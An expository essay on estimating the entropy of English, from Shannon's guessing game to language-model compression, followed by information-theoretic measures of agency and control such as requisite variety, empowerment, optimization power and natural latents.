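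Anyone who speaks English knows far more about its statistics than the tables contained. Shannon asked a person to guess an unfamiliar passage letter by letter, and gave the correct letter after each mistake. In a passage of 129 letters and spaces, 89 guesses were right. Most of the errors came at the beginning of a word or syllable. Shannon replaced every correctly guessed letter with a dash. The shortened text still determines the whole passage, because an identical twin of the guesser would make the same guesses and could fill in the dashes. In a second version, the person kept guessing until they were right, and Shannon wrote down the number of guesses in place of each letter.

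Shannon used 100 passages of 15 letters each from Dumas Malone's biography *Jefferson the Virginian*, and ran a similar test in which the guesser already knew 100 letters. The guesser could consult a dictionary and frequency tables. *Entropy Rate Estimation for English via a Large Cognitive Experiment* (Ren, Takahashi and Tanaka-Ishii, 2019) states that Shannon's wife was the only subject. Shannon himself thanked Mary Shannon and B. M. Oliver for help with the experimental work.

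The numbers of guesses yield an upper bound on the entropy. The twin can turn them back into letters, so they have the same entropy as the text. If q₁ is the fraction of letters guessed at the first attempt, q₂ the fraction at the second, and so on, that entropy is at most −Σ q log₂ q. With 100 known letters, the results were:

| Successful guess | Times in 100 | Contribution to −Σ q log₂ q (bits) |
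|---|---|---|
| 1st | 80 | 0.258 |
| 2nd | 7 | 0.269 |
| 4th | 3 | 0.152 |
| 5th | 4 | 0.186 |
| 6th | 2 | 0.113 |
| 7th, 9th, 12th and 14th | 1 each | 0.266 in total |
| Total | 100 | 1.24 |

Shannon smoothed the small counts before calculating and reported 1.3 bits per letter. His lower bound was 0.6, from the formula

Σ i (qᵢ − qᵢ₊₁) log₂ i

The bounds differ because the number of guesses does not show how confident the guesser was. Suppose the first guess is right 80 per cent of the time and the second guess the other 20 per cent. The likeliest letter might have a probability of 0.8 every time, which gives 0.72 bits per letter. Or 60 per cent of the letters might be certain and the rest an even choice between two, which gives 0.4 bits. These are the upper and lower bounds that Shannon's formulas give. He proved the lower bound only for a guesser who always names the likeliest remaining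 letter, and used rough calculations to argue that it also held for people.

In *Refining the Estimated Entropy of English by Shannon Game Simulation*, Mahoney had a compression program play Shannon's game, because the program's true entropy was known. As the program processed more text, the true value moved from near the upper bound towards the lower one. Mahoney inferred that English has at most about 1.1 bits per letter, though his program used only the previous five letters and may be a poor guide to human readers.

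A hundred observations are also very few. Ren and colleagues repeated the game online with 683 people, who predicted 172,954 letters in sentences from the *Wall Street Journal*. Nine in ten estimates from random samples of 100 sessions fell between 1.12 and 1.47 bits, and small samples tended to give values that were too low. The researchers then kept the 1,000 best sessions, extrapolated to unlimited context, and got a final upper bound of 1.22 bits. Participants could look up the sentences, which may have lowered the figure. *Entropy of Ukrainian* (2026) reports about 1.20 bits from a similar online game, although Ukrainian has 33 letters.

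### Bets and word counts

In 1978 Thomas Cover and R. C. King had people bet on the next letter, which reveals their confidence. The gambler divides all the available money among the 27 symbols, and the bank pays 27 times the stake on the right one. If the gambler starts with one dollar and has S dollars after n letters, the estimate is

log₂ 27 − (1/n) log₂ S

The method rests on a theorem, stated by Dębowski (2018) in *The Puzzling Entropy Rate of Human Languages*, that no betting strategy can push this figure below the entropy rate in the long run. Twelve people bet on 75 letters from *Jefferson the Virginian*, and their individual results ranged from 1.29 to 1.90 bits. Combining their bets gave 1.25 bits. At that rate, one dollar would grow to about 10⁷⁹ dollars by the end of the passage. The method takes a lot of patience, and most participants gave up when Ren and colleagues tried it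 online.

Brown, Della Pietra and colleagues (1992), in *An Estimate of an Upper Bound for the Entropy of English*, replaced the human guesser with a computer model. It predicted each word from the two before it, using counts from 583 million words of news, office letters, court depositions and novels. Many three-word sequences never occurred in that text, so the model blended their frequencies with those of word pairs and single words. They then calculated the model's cross-entropy, the average number of bits per character needed to encode text using the model, on about six million characters of other text. It was 1.75 bits, compared with 4.46 for a simple Huffman code. The 1.75 figure is higher than the human estimates, but the sample was far larger and the task included capitals, digits and punctuation.

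Cross-entropy is never below the true entropy, so every better model lowers the upper bound. The bound is valid only if the modellers have not used the test text. Otherwise, as Brown and colleagues pointed out, a model could give that text a probability of one, and the entropy of English would appear to be zero.

### Chomsky's objection

The linguist Noam Chomsky rejected this approach in *Three Models for the Description of Language* (1956). He argued that no process with a finite number of states can produce all the sentences of English and only those, and that Shannon's series of approximations gets no closer to doing so as the order rises. English sentences can contain other sentences, so any amount of text can come between an "if" and its "then", including more if-then pairs. A process with a fixed amount of memory cannot keep track of all the unfinished pairs once there are enough of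 them.

Chomsky also argued that a sentence's probability does not determine whether it is grammatical. "Colorless green ideas sleep furiously" is grammatical, but the same words in reverse order are not. In 1957 he argued that neither had ever occurred in English, so a statistical model would rule out both. Frequency also reflects facts unrelated to grammar. People mention New York more often than Dayton, Ohio, but both names are equally grammatical.

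The claim about the green ideas depends on estimating probabilities by counting whole sequences. Peter Norvig's reply, *On Chomsky and the Two Cultures of Statistical Learning*, considers a model with a vocabulary of 100,000 words that predicts each word from the previous two. This model needs 10¹⁵ probabilities, far too many to estimate by counting, so any usable model has to generalise from sequences it has seen to ones it has not. Pereira, in *Formal grammar and information theory*, did this with a model that sorted words into 16 overlapping classes. Trained on newspaper text, it made Chomsky's sentence about 200,000 times as probable as the reversed one.

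The example of New York is harder to answer, because a rare grammatical sentence can be less probable than a common mistake. In 2017 Lau, Clark and Lappin proposed that string probabilities could nevertheless be the basis of a theory of grammar, and Sprouse, Yankama and colleagues disputed the proposal in *Colorless green ideas do sleep furiously*. The objection matters much less for Shannon's purpose, because a telegraph company can shorten its codes by using the popularity of New York, just as it can by using a rule of grammar.

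Chomsky's result about finite memory still applies to any language model that reads at most a fixed number of tokens. But people rarely write sentences nested deeply enough to exceed that limit, so the limit adds almost nothing to the model's prediction loss, measured in bits per letter.

### From speech recognition to neural networks

Pereira describes forty years in which linguists in Chomsky's tradition and researchers in Shannon's had little to do with each other. Shannon's approach survived partly because speech recognition needed it. "Ice cream" and "I scream" sound nearly the same, so a recogniser treats the speaker's words as a message and the sound as the output of a noisy channel. It chooses the words that maximise

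P(sound given words) × P(words)

The second factor comes from a language model, which gives "ice cream" a far higher probability after "a bowl of". By 1977 speech researchers at IBM were using perplexity, 2 to the power of the cross-entropy, to measure how hard a recognition task was. Brown and colleagues, also at IBM, reported that lower cross-entropy led directly to better results in speech recognition, translation and spelling correction.

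Neural networks later replaced the tables of counts. A network calculates the probabilities from adjustable numbers called parameters, and can treat similar contexts alike even if one of them never appeared in its training text. By 2019 the network Transformer-XL, which based its predictions on several hundred preceding characters, needed 1.08 bits per character on Wikipedia text reduced to Shannon's 27 symbols.

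Training adjusts the parameters to make the actual next token as probable as possible. For a text of n tokens x₁ to xₙ, it minimises

L = −(1/n) Σ log₂ q(xᵢ given x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

where q is the probability that the model gives. On a long text from a stable source, L approaches the cross-entropy. For a single choice with true probabilities p, the cross-entropy splits into two parts:

−Σ p log₂ q = −Σ p log₂ p + Σ p log₂ (p/q)

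The first term on the right is the entropy of the source, which training cannot change. The second is never negative, and it is zero only if the model's probabilities are correct. It measures the extra code length caused by wrong estimates, such as the extra 0.05 digits per report when an engineer misjudges the railway signal box.

The same quantity measures compression. Arithmetic coding turns any such model into a compressor:

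1. The encoder starts with the interval from 0 to 1 and divides it among the possible first tokens in proportion to their probabilities.
2. It keeps the part that belongs to the actual token, then divides that part among the possible next tokens, and so on to the end of the text.
3. The final interval is as wide as the product of all the probabilities. The encoder sends a binary fraction that identifies it.

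If three successive tokens have probabilities of 1/2, 1/4 and 1/8, the interval is 1/64 wide, and identifying it takes about six digits. In general, as *Haiku to Opus in Just 10 bits* (2026) explains, the number of digits is approximately

Σ −log₂ q(xᵢ given x₁, …, xᵢ₋₁)

which is nL. A model trained to predict the next token is therefore also a model trained to compress. The receiver decodes the text with a copy of the model that must calculate exactly the same probabilities, and so takes the place of Shannon's identical twin. The relation also works in reverse. *Synchronizing Probabilities in Model-Driven Lossless Compression* (2026) points out that every lossless compressor implies a probability model, since giving a text a short code amounts to treating it as likely.

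### How far models compress English

In *Nacrith*, Tacconelli (2026) built a compressor from a small language model with 135 million parameters and a running count of token sequences in the document being compressed. The table compares it with other programs on 100 million bytes of Wikipedia and on a British government report from October 2025. In plain English text, one byte is one character.

| Compressor | Wikipedia (bits per byte) | Government report (bits per byte) |
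|---|---|---|
| gzip | 2.92 | 2.19 |
| xz | 1.99 | 1.74 |
| CMIX, which learns only from the file itself | 1.17 | 1.15 |
| ts_zip, with a language model | 1.11 | 0.96 |
| Nacrith, with a language model | 0.94 | 0.72 |

Nacrith's figures are below the human upper bounds of 1.22 to 1.3 bits, but the comparison is unfair. Shannon's guesser chose from 27 symbols and had 100 letters of context. The compressors had the harder task of reproducing capitals, punctuation and, for Wikipedia, formatting codes, but Nacrith could look back 2,048 tokens. The human figures are also only upper bounds, so people may predict text better than the guessing game can show.

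Models predict tokens, so researchers have to convert their results into bits per character. A model that needs 3 bits per token needs 0.63 bits per character on web pages with 4.79 characters per token, but 0.76 on poems with 3.93. Comparing bits per token would hide this difference. A tokenizer can often divide the same text in several ways, too. The text's true probability under the model is the sum of the probabilities of all these divisions, so a code based on only one is slightly longer than necessary.

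Memorised text is a more serious problem, because it breaks Brown and colleagues' rule that test samples must be unseen. Nacrith's model had almost certainly seen Wikipedia and *Alice's Adventures in Wonderland* during training, but it could not have seen the government report, which came out a year after the model. Tacconelli argues that memorisation cannot be the main explanation, since Nacrith needed 0.72 bits per byte for the report and 0.92 for *Alice*. But the report is easier for every program to compress, and even xz needed only 1.74 bits per byte for it, against 2.55 for *Alice*. A comparison with CMIX, which has no earlier training, is a better test. Nacrith's output is 44 per cent smaller than CMIX's on *Alice* and 37 per cent smaller on the report. Memorisation may explain some of that difference, but most of Nacrith's advantage remains on this one unseen document.

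Scheibner, Smith and Bialek (2025), in *Large language models and the entropy of English*, measured how prediction improves with context. They tested four models with 1 to 8 billion parameters on web pages. With 100 characters of context, the results lay within Shannon's bounds. Predictions kept improving up to about 10,000 characters, with no sign of levelling off, whereas results for poetry seemed to reach a plateau. So part of the models' advantage over Shannon's guesser comes from having more context.

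It is therefore uncertain whether English has a fixed positive entropy per letter. In 1990 Wolfgang Hilberg replotted Shannon's results and concluded that the value falls towards zero as the context grows. Dębowski finds this dubious, because a long enough text would then become almost completely predictable. He also doubts that language is ergodic, because reading further in one book does not bring its word frequencies closer to the average for all books. For example, "lemma" is common in a mathematics textbook and "love" in a romance.

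### Does prediction recover meaning?

As in Shannon's theory, meaning matters to a predictor only where it affects which words come next. Brown and colleagues called their three-word method "almost moronic" from a linguistic point of view, since it ignored meaning and most of grammar. They expected that models using meaning and more of grammar would predict better.

Emily Bender and Alexander Koller argued in 2020 that a system trained only on text cannot learn meaning, because meaning connects words with things outside the text. They imagined an octopus that taps an undersea cable between two stranded people and learns to imitate their replies. When one of them asks how to build a weapon against a bear, the octopus does not know what the words refer to. Likewise, a model trained only on telegrams from the merchants who write "wheat" for copper would be identical whichever commodity they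 meant.

The opposing argument is that ordinary text contains far more clues than those telegrams. Across a library, wheat appears with harvests and flour, and copper with mines and wire, so a good predictor has to learn how the two differ. Prediction can recover much of meaning if meaning consists largely of such relations, but text alone is not enough if it also requires contact with actual wheat. Much of the dispute is about which of these "meaning" refers to, and a lower cross-entropy doesn't resolve that question.

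Experiments can test whether a predictor learns the situation behind a text. In 2022 Kenneth Li and colleagues trained a network on lists of moves in the board game Othello, without showing it a board or the rules. They could read the positions of the pieces from the network's internal activity, and when they altered that activity, its predicted moves changed to match the altered board. In 2025 Keyon Vafa and colleagues trained a model on the orbits of planets. It predicted the paths well, but when they trained it further to calculate the forces on the planets, the results did not follow Newton's law of gravitation. Good prediction can come from a correct picture of the situation or from shortcuts that work only on similar data.

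Some facts matter to a reader but hardly affect a model's cross-entropy. In a detective novel of 500,000 letters with eight equally likely suspects, the murderer's identity carries 3 bits of information by Shannon's measure, or 0.000006 bits per letter. A model that fails to predict the murderer can therefore have almost the same cross-entropy as one that succeeds.

Predicting what people write also differs from predicting what is true. *Express Your Doubts* (2025) argues that researchers should not treat a model's token probabilities as its estimates of how likely real-world events are. Suppose a track is blocked one time in ten, and a careless clerk reports half of these cases as "clear" but makes no other mistakes. The best predictor of his reports gives "blocked" a probability of 5 per cent. More of his reports would only confirm that figure, even though the track is blocked 10 per cent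 of the time.

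## Information measures applied to agency and control

Since the 1950s, researchers have used Shannon's quantities, or close relatives of them, to measure how much a machine, an animal or a person can do. Shannon had warned against carrying his terms into new fields without fresh evidence. Entropy is an established measure because theorems prove it is the exact limit on compression, and few measures of action have similar theorems behind them. Requisite variety, the Touchette–Lloyd bound on feedback, and condensation all limit what anyone can achieve. Empowerment is also an exact limit, but on a different task from the one its users care about. Optimization power and equating utility with description length mostly restate an idea in bits.

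### Requisite variety

The English psychiatrist W. Ross Ashby studied regulation, such as the way an animal keeps its temperature steady while the weather changes. He used "variety" for the number of different states that something can take, or for the base-2 logarithm of that number. In 1956 he published the law of requisite variety, which in logarithms is

V(outcomes) ≥ V(disturbances) − V(responses)

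A knock can leave a six-position railway turntable 0 to 5 positions out of line. An operator sees how far it has moved but can turn it only by 0, 2 or 4 positions. This is enough to bring it to position 0 or 1 every time. No strategy can always bring it to the same position, because each turn brings only one of the six misalignments to any given position, so three turns can bring at most three of them there. In bits, log₂ 6 − log₂ 3 = 1, the logarithm of the two remaining outcomes. To line up the turntable every time, the operator needs all six possible turns, from 0 to 5 positions.

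The law also has a version with entropies. If D is the disturbance, R the response and O the outcome, then

H(O) ≥ H(D) − I(D;R)

The proof relies on the fact that, once the response is fixed, different disturbances give different outcomes. Therefore H(O) ≥ H(O|R) ≥ H(D|R), and H(D|R) is the right side of the formula. *Towards Quantum Cybernetics* (2015) describes the mutual information as the information the regulator can use to reach the goal. An operator who cannot see the turntable has none of this information, so the uncertainty stays at 2.58 bits whatever turns are available. Ashby recognised that the formula is related to Shannon's Theorem 10, which concerns the second line that reports a noisy line's errors.

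Shannon's theorem also guarantees success when there is enough capacity, but Ashby's law has no such guarantee. If the operator may turn the turntable by 0, 1 or 3 positions, the law still allows as few as two outcomes, but the best strategy leaves three.

Dewhurst (1991), in *The Status of Requisite Variety*, called the law of requisite variety a "limited tautology" that a wide class of phenomena contradicts. The law assumes that the same response to two different disturbances never gives the same outcome. A turntable with a stop breaks this assumption, because turning it clockwise until it hits the stop corrects all six misalignments. The law can be adjusted for this kind of help, as *The Law of Requisite Variety* does for passive buffering, but calculating the size of the adjustment requires knowledge of the particular machine. *What is a Systems Approach?* (2008) points out that the law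 is a mathematical theorem, not a physical law. Calling it a tautology is therefore a weak objection, since the same is true of Shannon's theorems. Dewhurst's stronger objection is that many real controllers do not meet the law's condition.

Counting responses can also mislead when the responses are of the wrong kind. *An Information-Theoretic Formalism for Multiscale Structure in Complex Systems* (2014) objects that the law ignores the scale at which variety acts. For instance, an animal's thousands of different antibodies do not help it against a wolf. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026), which applies the law to human control of AI, argues that only what a system will do counts, not what it can do. An operator who would never press an off switch in time gains no control from having one.

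### Feedback and one random bit

Ashby counted responses. Touchette and Lloyd (2000), in *Information-Theoretic Limits of Control*, asked how much a controller gains by looking before it acts. An open-loop controller acts without measuring the system, like a timer that switches on a heater at six o'clock. A closed-loop controller measures first, like a thermostat. If X is the state of the system and C the state of the controller, their bound is

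ΔH_closed ≤ ΔH_open + I(X;C)

Each ΔH is the amount by which the controller reduces the system's entropy.

Their simplest example is a single binary digit, equally likely to be 0 or 1, which the controller can leave alone or reverse. A controller that doesn't read the digit can't reduce its entropy, because a random digit is just as random after a reversal. A controller that reads the digit can reverse every 1 and leave every 0, so the digit always ends up as 0, and one bit of information has removed one bit of entropy. If the sensor is wrong one time in ten, the digit ends up as 1 one time in ten, with an entropy of 0.47 bits. The controller has then removed 0.53 bits, which equals the mutual information between the digit and the sensor's reading. A controller that could set the digit to 0 directly would not need to read it.

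The proof rests on an observation in their longer paper, *Information-theoretic approach to the study of control systems*. After a measurement, a closed-loop controller is in the position of an open-loop controller that starts with fewer possible states. In symbols, with X′ as the final state,

H(X) − H(X′) ≤ I(X;C) + [H(X|C) − H(X′|C)]

The bracketed term is the average entropy that the actions themselves remove from the states that remain possible. It cannot exceed the most entropy that an open-loop action can remove from any starting distribution.

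Those last words matter. Suppose a wagon is equally likely to be on any of four tracks. One lever setting sends wagons from tracks 1 and 2 to platform A, from 3 to B and from 4 to C. The other sends wagons from 3 and 4 to A, from 1 to B and from 2 to C. A signalman who does not know where the wagon is can remove only half a bit of the initial 2 bits of uncertainty. If he learns which pair of tracks it is on, he can always send it to A and remove both bits, so one bit of information increases the reduction by 1.5 bits. The bound still holds, because a lever setting can remove one bit by itself when the wagon is equally likely to be on either track of a suitable pair, and adding the one bit he learns gives 2. With two groups of 1,024 tracks instead of two pairs, one bit of information raises the reduction from 5 bits to 11.

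A bit of information can therefore provide more than one bit of control when we compare two controllers facing the same situation, contrary to a popular reading of the result. Answering a question from Wentworth, dr s (2023) similarly concluded in *One bit of observation can unlock many of optimization* that one observed bit can enable arbitrarily many bits of optimization.

A controller can also reduce entropy without succeeding. One that sets every signal to "blocked" removes as much uncertainty as one that sets every signal to "clear". Touchette and Lloyd accept that control takes more than reducing entropy, and call the ability to limit it a prerequisite.

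For some machines, however, the same reasoning limits a task unrelated to entropy. Suppose a machine's position error doubles at every step, and an operator wants to keep it within 1 centimetre on either side of zero. A report of "left" or "right" at each step is enough. The operator lets the error double and then shifts the machine 1 centimetre the other way, so an error of 0.7 becomes 1.4 and then 0.4. The operator needs at least one binary digit per step because, over n steps, the machine multiplies any difference between two starting positions by 2ⁿ, and identical reports lead to identical corrections. Each sequence of reports can therefore work for only 1/2ⁿ of the starting range, so the operator needs at least 2ⁿ sequences.

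Touchette and Lloyd showed that controlling a chaotic system requires a sensor capacity of at least λ bits per step if every available adjustment spreads the uncertainty by a factor of at least 2^λ per step. Control engineers later proved data-rate theorems for a broad class of linear systems, showing that a minimum capacity is necessary and that exceeding it is sufficient. These theorems are the closest counterpart in control to Shannon's theorems for communication. Delvenne and Sandberg extended Touchette and Lloyd's analysis to other measures of cost, according to *Information-theoretic formulation of dynamical systems* (2021), which develops a related theory and uses it to reduce drag in turbulent flow.

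### Empowerment

In 2005 Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed a measure of how much an agent could do from where it stands, whatever it wants. They treated the world as a channel. The agent's actions, A, are the input, and what its sensors show some time later, S, is the output. Empowerment is the capacity of this channel:

E = max I(A;S), over all probabilities for the actions

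Suppose an agent on a grid can stay where it is or move one cell north, south, east or west, and a move into a wall leaves it in place. In the open, the five actions lead to five different cells, so the agent's empowerment is log₂ 5, or 2.32 bits. In a corner, two of the moves hit a wall, so the agent can reach only three cells and its empowerment is log₂ 3, or 1.58 bits.

| Position | Cells within reach of one move | Empowerment (bits) | Cells within reach of two moves | Empowerment (bits) |
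|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open floor | 5 | 2.32 | 13 | 3.70 |
| Beside a wall | 4 | 2.00 | 9 | 3.17 |
| Corner | 3 | 1.58 | 6 | 2.58 |

Salge, Glackin and Polani (2013) explain in *Empowerment* that the measure depends on what an agent can perceive as well as what it can influence. If an agent on the open floor can sense only how far north it is, it can distinguish three outcomes, so its empowerment falls to 1.58 bits.

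Because empowerment is a channel capacity, Shannon's coding theorem applies to it. If the agent were returned to the same cell after every move, it could send an observer up to 2.32 bits per move. *Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (2026) notes that the number refers to this coding task over repeated uses of the channel. The paper also uses a closed-loop version, in which the agent observes the results of its actions and adjusts later ones.

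Empowerment measures how well an agent can signal with its movements, which few people who want to know how powerful an agent is care about. It counts the outcomes an agent can tell apart, regardless of whether any of them is worth having. A prisoner who can choose among five numbered cells has the same empowerment as a traveller who can choose among five cities. A long time horizon helps somewhat, since the traveller's choices lead to many more outcomes than the prisoner's, but some situations still have many distinguishable outcomes that are all bad.

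The number also depends on how finely the agent measures. A robot arm that can stop anywhere along a metre has 6.6 bits if its sensor distinguishes centimetres and 10 bits if it distinguishes millimetres. *Thermodynamic Limits of Physical Intelligence* (2026) warns that the value can become infinite in idealised systems without noise. Even a finite value may be hard to compute. *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) judges that the standard method needs too much computation for a robot to use while it is running, and proposes a faster one.

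Two papers from April 2026 try to make the concept of empowerment more precise. *Active Inference* (2026) distinguishes the control an agent has from the control it believes it has, called subjective empowerment. A person in a room with an unlocked door can leave, but has less subjective empowerment if they think the door is locked. The paper finds that subjective empowerment increases as one type of simulated agent explores, even though nobody programmed the agent to seek it. *Multi-Agent Empowerment and Emergence of Complex Behavior in Groups* (2026) points out that the definition for one agent does not directly apply to several interacting agents. If two people stand at a narrow doorway, either can go through, but the result of one person's step depends on what the other does.

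### Optimization power

Empowerment leaves out what the agent wants. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, started from preferences. In *Measuring Optimization Power* (Yudkowsky, 2008), he ranked the possible outcomes from best to worst and asked what fraction of them are at least as good as the one the agent achieved:

optimization power = −log₂ (fraction of outcomes at least as good)

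An agent that gets the second best of eight outcomes has a fraction of 2/8 and a power of 2 bits. MacDermott and Gietelink Oldenziel (2023), in *Towards Measures of Optimisation*, use this example and add a default distribution, which gives the probability of each outcome if the agent does nothing. The choice of distribution can change the result completely. Suppose a captain steers a boat to the second best of eight harbours:

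| Assumption about where the boat would drift | Probability of a result at least as good | Optimization power (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| All eight harbours are equally likely | 1/4 | 2.00 |
| The best harbour has two quays, which count separately, and all nine places are equally likely | 1/3 | 1.58 |
| The current leads to one of the two best harbours nine times in ten | 9/10 | 0.15 |
| The current leads there once in a thousand times | 1/1,000 | 9.97 |

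The captain and the voyage are the same in every row. Carnap and Bar-Hillel had the same problem with their logical probabilities, which changed when a word was added to the language. Yudkowsky acknowledges that his measure needs a distribution, and interprets the result as how surprised an observer would be by the outcome if there were no optimizer. That is a reasonable thing to measure, but two people can compare their figures only if they agree on what would have happened without the optimizer.

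The measure does correspond to a task, because someone who picks outcomes blindly from the default distribution needs 2ᵇ attempts on average to match a result of b bits. The captain's 2 bits therefore correspond to four blind attempts. But this number is only the reciprocal of the fraction from which the measure is calculated. Unlike Shannon's limits, which hold for every possible code, optimization power compares an agent only with blind chance and gives no limit on what a better method could do.

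Readers of the essay raised further objections. One pointed out that a high score is not always evidence of an optimizer. If every optimizer under consideration would achieve at least 100 bits, a result of 10 bits is evidence against an optimizer, even though chance would produce such a result only once in 1,024 tries. More bits may also bring almost no benefit. In an example from *How to measure optimisation power*, solutions have values between 0 and 1, and half of them are worth at least 0.99. One bit is enough to reach that half, and another 100 bits can add at most 0.01.

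### Utility as code length

In 2021 John Wentworth connected preferences with compression more directly. He showed that an agent that maximizes expected utility is also minimizing the expected length of a description of the world, in a code that gives short descriptions to outcomes it likes. To build the code, give each outcome x a probability proportional to 2^u(x), where u is its utility. The ideal code length for an outcome is minus the logarithm of its probability, so

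expected code length = log₂ Σ 2^u(x) − expected utility

The first term on the right does not depend on what the agent does. Suppose a train can be cancelled, late or on time, with utilities of 0, 1 and 2. The probabilities are 1/7, 2/7 and 4/7, and the code lengths are 2.81, 1.81 and 0.81 bits. Getting a late train to run on time raises the utility by 1 and shortens the code by one bit.

The equation is correct, and it lets people apply results about cross-entropy to decisions. But it holds for any preferences over a finite list of outcomes, so it cannot show that one agent has goals and another does not. The number of bits also depends on the scale of the utilities as well as the preferences. Utilities of 0, 10 and 20 lead to the same choices, but with them the punctual train saves ten bits instead of one.

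### Maximum-entropy goal-directedness

Yudkowsky had suggested in 2008 that it makes sense to treat something as an optimizer when this shortens the description of what it does. MacDermott and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring Goal-Directedness*, developed a formal measure in this spirit. They ask how much better an observer can predict a system's actions by assuming that it pursues a given goal. The observer may use only predictions that assume some level of success at the goal and are otherwise as random as possible. For a single choice among n actions, the measure is

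the highest average of log₂ q that such a prediction achieves, plus log₂ n

where q is the probability that the observer gave to the action the system took. A system that acts at random scores zero.

Suppose half of all signals are clear, and a train should move when the track is clear and stand still when it is blocked. A driver who always gets this right scores 1 bit, and one who gets it right nine times in ten scores 0.53 bits. A driver who always drives on gets it right half the time but scores zero.

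Any behaviour maximizes some utility function, for example one that rewards exactly the actions the system took. MacDermott and colleagues avoid this trivial result by allowing goals that concern only other variables, such as where the train ends up. They proved that multiplying the utilities by a constant does not change the score, which removes the difficulty with the punctual train. They also proved that the score is zero for any variable the system cannot influence.

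Their experiments used a small grid in which an agent has to reach a goal without falling off a cliff. As the researchers made the agent act at random more often, its score for the goal fell towards zero. When they enlarged the goal area, a perfect agent's score also fell, since reaching an easy target is weaker evidence of aiming at it. One would expect these results from a sensible measure, but they do not show that it works on large neural networks, and the team leaves testing that to future work.

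Arithmetic coding can turn the better predictions into a shorter record of the system's actions, and the score is the most that predictions of this kind can shorten it. Other kinds of prediction may do better. "Always drives on" describes the third driver perfectly and saves a full bit, while the goal saves nothing. The rule "go on clear, stop on blocked" describes the first driver as well as the goal does. A high score therefore shows that a goal is a useful description of the system, but a system acting on a simple reflex can have the same score.

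### What survives a long chain of messages

Wentworth has also studied which features of the world an agent would have goals or beliefs about. In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, he describes abstraction as summarizing the information in one part of the world that is relevant to distant parts. He hypothesizes that many kinds of minds will arrive at roughly the same abstract concepts.

His 2021 Telephone Theorem, named after the children's whispering game, describes how information passes along a chain in which each stage depends only on the one before. The amount of information about the start cannot increase from stage to stage, so it approaches a limit. According to the theorem, each stage in that limit perfectly passes on whatever information remains.

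Suppose a chain of clerks relays a two-word report. The first word is "track" or "bridge" and the second is "clear" or "blocked", and all four combinations are equally likely. Every clerk copies the first word correctly but has a 10% chance of reversing the second. The original report contains 2 bits of information. After one clerk, 1.53 bits remain; after two, 1.32; and after ten, 1.01. As the chain gets longer, the amount approaches 1 bit, because the first word is preserved and the information in the second is gradually lost.

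This is a proven limit on what anyone at the far end of the chain can learn by any method. But it applies only to endless chains and doesn't specify how long a finite chain must be to come close to it. If each clerk gets the second word wrong only once in a million times, 0.99 bits of it still remain after a thousand clerks. That word counts as lost under the theorem, although any real office would consider it reliable.

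### Natural latents

Wentworth and Lorell (2025), in *Natural Latents*, ask when two people who explain the same observations in different ways can translate between their concepts. A latent variable is something that a person does not observe but uses to explain what they do observe. In the exact version of the theory, a latent is natural if it meets two conditions:

1. Once its value is known, the observations are independent of each other.
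2. Each observation alone is enough to work out its value.

*Elementary condensation* (Kirchner, 2026) gives an example of a natural latent. A coin toss picks a topic, animals or tools. Three words follow, each chosen by another toss, from "cat" and "dog" if the topic is animals or from "hammer" and "saw" if it is tools. The topic is a natural latent because any one word reveals it and, once a reader knows the topic, the first word doesn't help them predict the second.

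Now suppose someone else explains the three words with a different variable, M, and that the words are also independent given M. The first two words each reveal the topic, so if the topic were still uncertain given M, they would not be independent. M must therefore determine the topic. It follows that two natural latents for the same observations always determine each other, so their users can translate between them.

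Wentworth and Lorell prove that their conditions are both necessary and sufficient for a guarantee of this kind. Their theorem therefore establishes when translation, a task that can be described without the theory, is certain to succeed. The theorem gives a yes-or-no answer rather than an amount, as entropy does, although approximate versions bound how much might be lost. Both people must also expect the same observations with the same probabilities, and many useful concepts do not meet the conditions exactly. For example, a single toss of a biased coin does not reveal the bias, although a thousand tosses nearly do. Whether most human concepts come close enough is an empirical question.

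### Condensation

Shannon's best codes make a message short but hard to consult. *Condensation* (Demski, 2025) explains an alternative by the mathematician Sam Eisenstat, which aims to minimize how much someone has to read to answer a question. It works like an information desk with a shelf of notebooks, each labelled with the questions it helps to answer. A visitor asks one or more questions at once, and the clerk fetches every notebook with a matching label. The aim is to keep the fetched stack small for every possible set of questions.

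In Kirchner's example, the questions are what the first, second and third words are. The topic contains one bit, and so does the choice of each word within the topic. The table shows how many bits the clerk has to read:

| How the desk files the information | Words 1 and 2 | All three words |
|---|---|---|
| Each word in its own notebook | 4 | 6 |
| The topic in a notebook with all three labels | 3 | 4 |
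| The topic in a notebook labelled only for words 2 and 3 | 4 | 5 |
| Entropy of the answers | 3 | 4 |

Shannon's limit on compression means that the clerk must read, on average, at least as many bits as the entropy of the answers. Only the second arrangement reaches this minimum, and it does so for every set of questions. A single compressed file would also hold everything in 4 bits, but the clerk would have to decode all of it to find one word.

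Eisenstat calls an arrangement that always reaches the minimum a perfect condensation, and proved that any two perfect condensations agree. For any group of questions, the notebooks whose labels include every question in the group together contain the same information in both arrangements. *A summary of Condensation and its relation to Natural Latents* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) shows that the agreement theorem for natural latents is a special case of this result.

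The minimum is not always achievable. Suppose a third signal is clear exactly when the first two match, and the first two are independent and equally likely to be clear or blocked. Any two of the three signals are then independent, so no notebook can usefully serve two of them. With one bit in each notebook, the clerk reads 3 bits to report all three signals, although the third follows from the others and the entropy is only 2 bits. Any arrangement that avoids this extra bit makes the clerk read an unnecessary one for some other question. So condensation, unlike compression, can get close to Shannon's limit only for some kinds of data.

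Demski adds that the theory doesn't account for how much computation is needed, and that the rules about labels look artificial. Kirchner treated each word position as a question, but someone who asked about phrases instead could end up with different concepts.

Kirchner also tried the score on small language models, using it to compare methods of extracting concepts. These included a sparse autoencoder, which splits a network's internal activity into features that are mostly inactive, and principal component analysis, an older method that finds the directions in which the activity varies most. On artificial data with seven hidden concepts, the autoencoder achieved 86 per cent of the best possible saving. It also did better on the opening words of children's stories. Principal component analysis did better on a task where the shared concept was which of 50 words had appeared, because the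 autoencoder used each of its few features for a single word. These results suggest that the score can compare methods, but Kirchner did not test the theory's main claim, that two good arrangements of real data agree.

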